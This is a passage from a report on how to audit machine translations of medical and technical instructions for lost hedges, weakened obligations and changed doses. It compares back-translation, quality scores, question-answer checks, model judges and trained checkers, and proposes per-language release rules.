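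Mehandru and colleagues found that back-translation helped physicians catch dangerous errors. It can also expose small shifts in meaning. In *Questionnaires on Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, a project to translate surveys into French, a question about whether students would "benefit from" more training came back into English as one about whether more training was "necessary". But finding a difference doesn't guarantee a good correction. After discussing it, the team replaced the French for "Could you benefit from" with wording that asked whether students thought the training necessary, which seems further from the original English.

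The main weakness is that the second translation can repair the error. Oksanen used a small open model, EuroLLM-1.7B, to translate the altered manuals back into English. With the ordinary model, 94% of the weakened obligations were visible in the English, but only 30% were visible after the model was trained on other manuals from the same manufacturer. In one case, the English manual required operators to collect used oil, and the altered Estonian version weakened this to "should". The trained model translated it back as "must", so an English reader would have seen nothing wrong.

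The model had learned the usual wording of such manuals. In 40% of the training pairs where the English contained an obligation such as "must", a faithful back-translation of the other language did not, often because that language used a plain imperative. The model therefore learned to write "must" regardless of the translation's wording. Its score on COMET, a standard measure of translation quality, still rose from 80.0 to 84.9. A hospital that trains a back-translator on its own leaflets to improve its accuracy could hide the errors its reviewers are looking for.

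Human back-translators can make the same kind of repair if they know what the original said. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, a study of spoken medical sentences, used professional back-translators who had not seen the English. An audit should do the same, and should use a general translation system when a machine does the back-translation.

An error in a back-translation also doesn't show which step went wrong. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark covering 29 target languages, uses back-translation because models compare two English sentences more reliably than they judge text in languages with little training data. *M-GATE* acknowledges that its score combines the quality of the outward and return translations. An auditor should therefore ask a bilingual rater about a suspicious back-translation before counting it as a failure.

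Back-translation can help choose which translations people should review, but it misses some major errors. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested this on 3,000 English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. The 20% of items that back-translation ranked as riskiest contained 67.1% of the major errors, so reviewers who read only those items would have missed about a third. A score based mainly on how unusual the source passage was found 71.0%, without translating anything back. The sample contained extra high-risk items, so the figures would probably differ for ordinary text.

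### Similarity and quality scores

Programs that give a translation one overall score are poorly suited to detecting an omission as small as a dropped "probably". In *M²PO* (2025), two widely used quality scores, KIWI-XXL and xCOMET, performed 11.6 and 10.8 points worse when the test included translations with partial omissions. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) found that scores detected omissions and changes of meaning inconsistently, and that no single score was reliable for every kind of error.

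Developers can still use such scores to compare the overall quality of systems or to spot garbled translations. But an auditor should not assume that every text scoring above some threshold, such as 0.95 for similarity, has kept its qualifiers.

### AskQE: comparing answers instead of sentences

A more specific method is to ask questions about the advice and see whether the translation gives the same answers. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, built a system that does this for English speakers who can't read the translation. One language model lists the facts in the English text, a classifier removes any that the text contradicts, and another model writes questions about the rest. That model then answers each question twice, once from the original and once from a back-translation. The final score is the average similarity of the paired answers:

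AskQE = (1/N) × Σ D(answer from original, answer from back-translation)

N is the number of questions, and D is a measure of similarity such as the overlap in words.

One invented example is the advice "This is probably viral; take up to four tablets a day, and come back if the fever lasts three days." Suppose a translation drops both "probably" and "up to", and the back-translation accurately shows both omissions.

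| Question | Answer from original | Answer from back-translation | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is causing the fever? | A virus | A virus | 1.0 |
| How many tablets can the patient take a day? | Up to four | Four | 0.5 |
| When should the patient come back? | If the fever lasts three days | If the fever lasts three days | 1.0 |

The average score is 0.83, which would not look alarming, because translations with nothing worse than a spelling mistake averaged 0.815 in tests on COVID-19 texts. A person reading the table would see the changed dose, which the average hides, but could not see that "probably" was lost, because none of the questions is about how sure the doctor is.

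Ki and colleagues acknowledge that AskQE had difficulty detecting changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small", which they classed as minor errors. They did not test hedges. The questions AskQE generated were mostly about facts; nearly a quarter were about an extent or quantity, and under 1% called for an opinion. This suggests the method is better suited to checking doses than certainty. A developer could add a fixed question for every text, such as "How sure is the writer about the cause?", but someone would need to test whether the answers reveal lost hedges.

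On real translation errors in biomedical texts, AskQE agreed with human experts on whether to accept a translation in 75.75% of cases. Agreement was 68.85% for a score that compares the original with the back-translation, and between about 60% and 64% for the other automatic scores. AskQE also relies on back-translation. Its designers argued that a good translation system was unlikely to mask errors, but Oksanen's later result shows that a higher quality score doesn't guarantee this.

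People seem to use the questions well. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether translated COVID-19 guidance was safe to share. Those who saw a table of questions and answers made the right decision 76.5% of the time, compared with 71.6% for those who saw a back-translation, 69.3% for a model's explanation of the translation's quality, and 64.7% for highlighted errors. The difference between the question tables and back-translation could be due to chance. In most groups, people recognised good translations more easily than bad ones, but a safety check most needs to catch the bad ones.

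### Model judges and trained checkers

A language model can compare the two texts directly, and *From 'May' to 'Is'* shows that a model judge can reflect people's average sense of certainty when both texts are in English. This may not hold across languages. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), models gave inconsistent verdicts on the same content in different languages, especially those with little training data, and neither larger models nor multilingual training fixed this. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used such judges and found that researchers often trusted them too much and relied on a single model.

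A judge may also treat a lost qualifier as unimportant. Oksanen asked Clef, a decision model, whether back-translations meant the same as the English manuals. Clef rated most pairs of "must" and "should" as equivalent and agreed with Oksanen's own reading of weakened obligations only 44% of the time, so its verdicts barely changed when the trained back-translator began hiding these errors. An auditor should ask a judge specifically about certainty or obligation, not whether two texts "mean the same", and check its answers against bilingual raters in every language.

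Training a model to look for lost qualifiers works better, at least on planted errors. Oksanen trained another copy of EuroLLM to compare the English with the translation and report differences. It detected 96% of the weakened obligations, 98% of the removed negations and 97% of the removed conditions. Before training, it had done little better than chance.

Most of the checker's alerts on real translations were false. Of 20 alerts on unaltered Finnish text, 19 concerned sentences that meant the same as the English. Ten of these came from *tulee*, an ordinary Finnish way to express an obligation, which the checker treated as "should". The one correct alert was for a missing "whenever possible", the kind of loss an audit is meant to catch. The checker also depended heavily on the errors in its training data, and it missed every change from a torque in newton metres (Nm) to a force in newtons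 (N). A medical version would need training on errors such as "mg" becoming "g", with the simple rule for numbers and units as a backup.

### Turning hedges into probabilities

A phrase-to-probability mapper is a program that estimates how confident a phrase will sound to readers. An auditor could run it on each original and its translation and subtract one estimate from the other, without recruiting new readers each time. The best mapper that Terranova and colleagues tested takes phrases that people have already rated, finds the ones most similar to the new phrase, and combines their ratings. Its estimates of readers' average confidence rating had a mean error of 7.5 percentage points, compared with 15 for a model trained on the ratings and 18 for a larger language model.

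An error of that size is too large to judge whether one translated hedge has shifted by five points. Over many claims, random errors partly cancel out. In the researchers' check, the mapper gave a calibration error of 0.48, almost the same as the 0.49 from people's ratings. But if the mapper rates every Japanese hedge five points too strong, averaging won't remove the error, and the auditor will wrongly attribute it to the translator. Terranova and colleagues warn that the program may measure similarity in an English-centred way. It also has ratings for only seven languages, all with plenty of training data, so it can't replace readers of Somali or Haitian Creole.

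| Check | Useful for | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for numbers and units | Changed doses | A lost "up to" or a reversed instruction |
| Back-translation | Showing an English reader what changed | Errors that the return translation repairs |
| Similarity and quality scores | Comparing systems in general | One lost word in a good sentence |
| Questions and answers | Changed facts and amounts | A change in how sure the writer sounds |
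| General model judge | Certainty changes between English texts | Changes it considers equivalent, such as "must" to "should" |
| Trained checker | Reversed or weakened instructions | Kinds of error absent from its training |
| Phrase-to-probability mapper | Average shifts over many hedges | Conditions attached to the wrong part |

A sensible audit would run the number rule on every text, use one or two of the other checks to choose texts for human review, and have raters read a random sample of the texts that raised no alert. Without that sample, the auditor can't know how many errors the automated checks missed.

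### Release rules for each language

The audit should lead to a separate decision for each language, because a system that is safe in Spanish may be dangerous in Somali. Good results elsewhere should not make up for a critical failure in a dose or warning. Hussein proposes a similar non-compensatory rule for voice assistants. Critical failures might include a reversed instruction to stop a medicine, a missing maximum dose, or a symptom left out of the advice on when to return for care.

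The definition of a critical error has to be narrow. In Seattle, professional translators made errors that could at least delay care in 7% of Spanish sections and 20% of Chinese ones. If any such error blocked a language, the professionals would fail too. Martos and colleagues did not publish how many of these errors were in the most harmful category, so it isn't clear whether the professionals would have passed under a narrower definition.

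Blocking a language after a single failure also rewards developers who test less. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing a test of 300 cases, but a 61% chance of passing a test of 50. The rule therefore needs a minimum sample size, set in advance. It will also block some good systems, since one that fails once in 1,000 cases has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300.

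After any failure, it is better to block the language until the developer has found and fixed the cause, even though this sometimes delays a good system. Allowing one failure in a larger sample would be fairer to good systems. One failure in 475 cases supports the same 1% limit as none in 300, and a system that fails once in 1,000 cases would pass about 92% of the time. But the hospital would then be releasing a system it had seen, for example, tell a patient to keep taking a medicine the doctor had stopped, and that would be hard to defend to the next patient who received such an instruction.

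Blocking a language can also harm patients by leaving them with English instructions or an unaudited phone app. The block should therefore apply only to unreviewed translations, so that the hospital could still use the system for drafts that a translator corrects. The hospital could also block only translations of medicine instructions and warnings, while allowing appointment reminders. American hospitals already have to provide human review for doses, so the rule would matter most for chatbots that the federal requirement doesn't cover.

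The rule for hedges can be looser, based on the comparison with professional translators. Martos and colleagues counted a machine translation as no worse than a professional one if the data ruled out a difference of 0.2 points or more on the five-point scale. The Spanish translations passed for adequacy and severity of errors. They failed for meaning, where the difference was 0.08 but could plausibly have been as high as 0.20. An audit could set similar limits for the average certainty shift and for the total change, and require a system to meet both. Nobody has established how large a shift must be to affect patients' decisions, so the first limits would be a matter of judgement.

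A pass applies only to the system tested. A new model, a changed prompt or an added summarising step could alter the hedges, so auditors should repeat at least a smaller version of the audit after any such change. After a failure, they should test new sentences as well as the one that failed, because a developer can easily fix one sentence without fixing the cause. Auditors should keep some test sentences private, because a model may have been trained on published ones such as "hold the kidney medicine".
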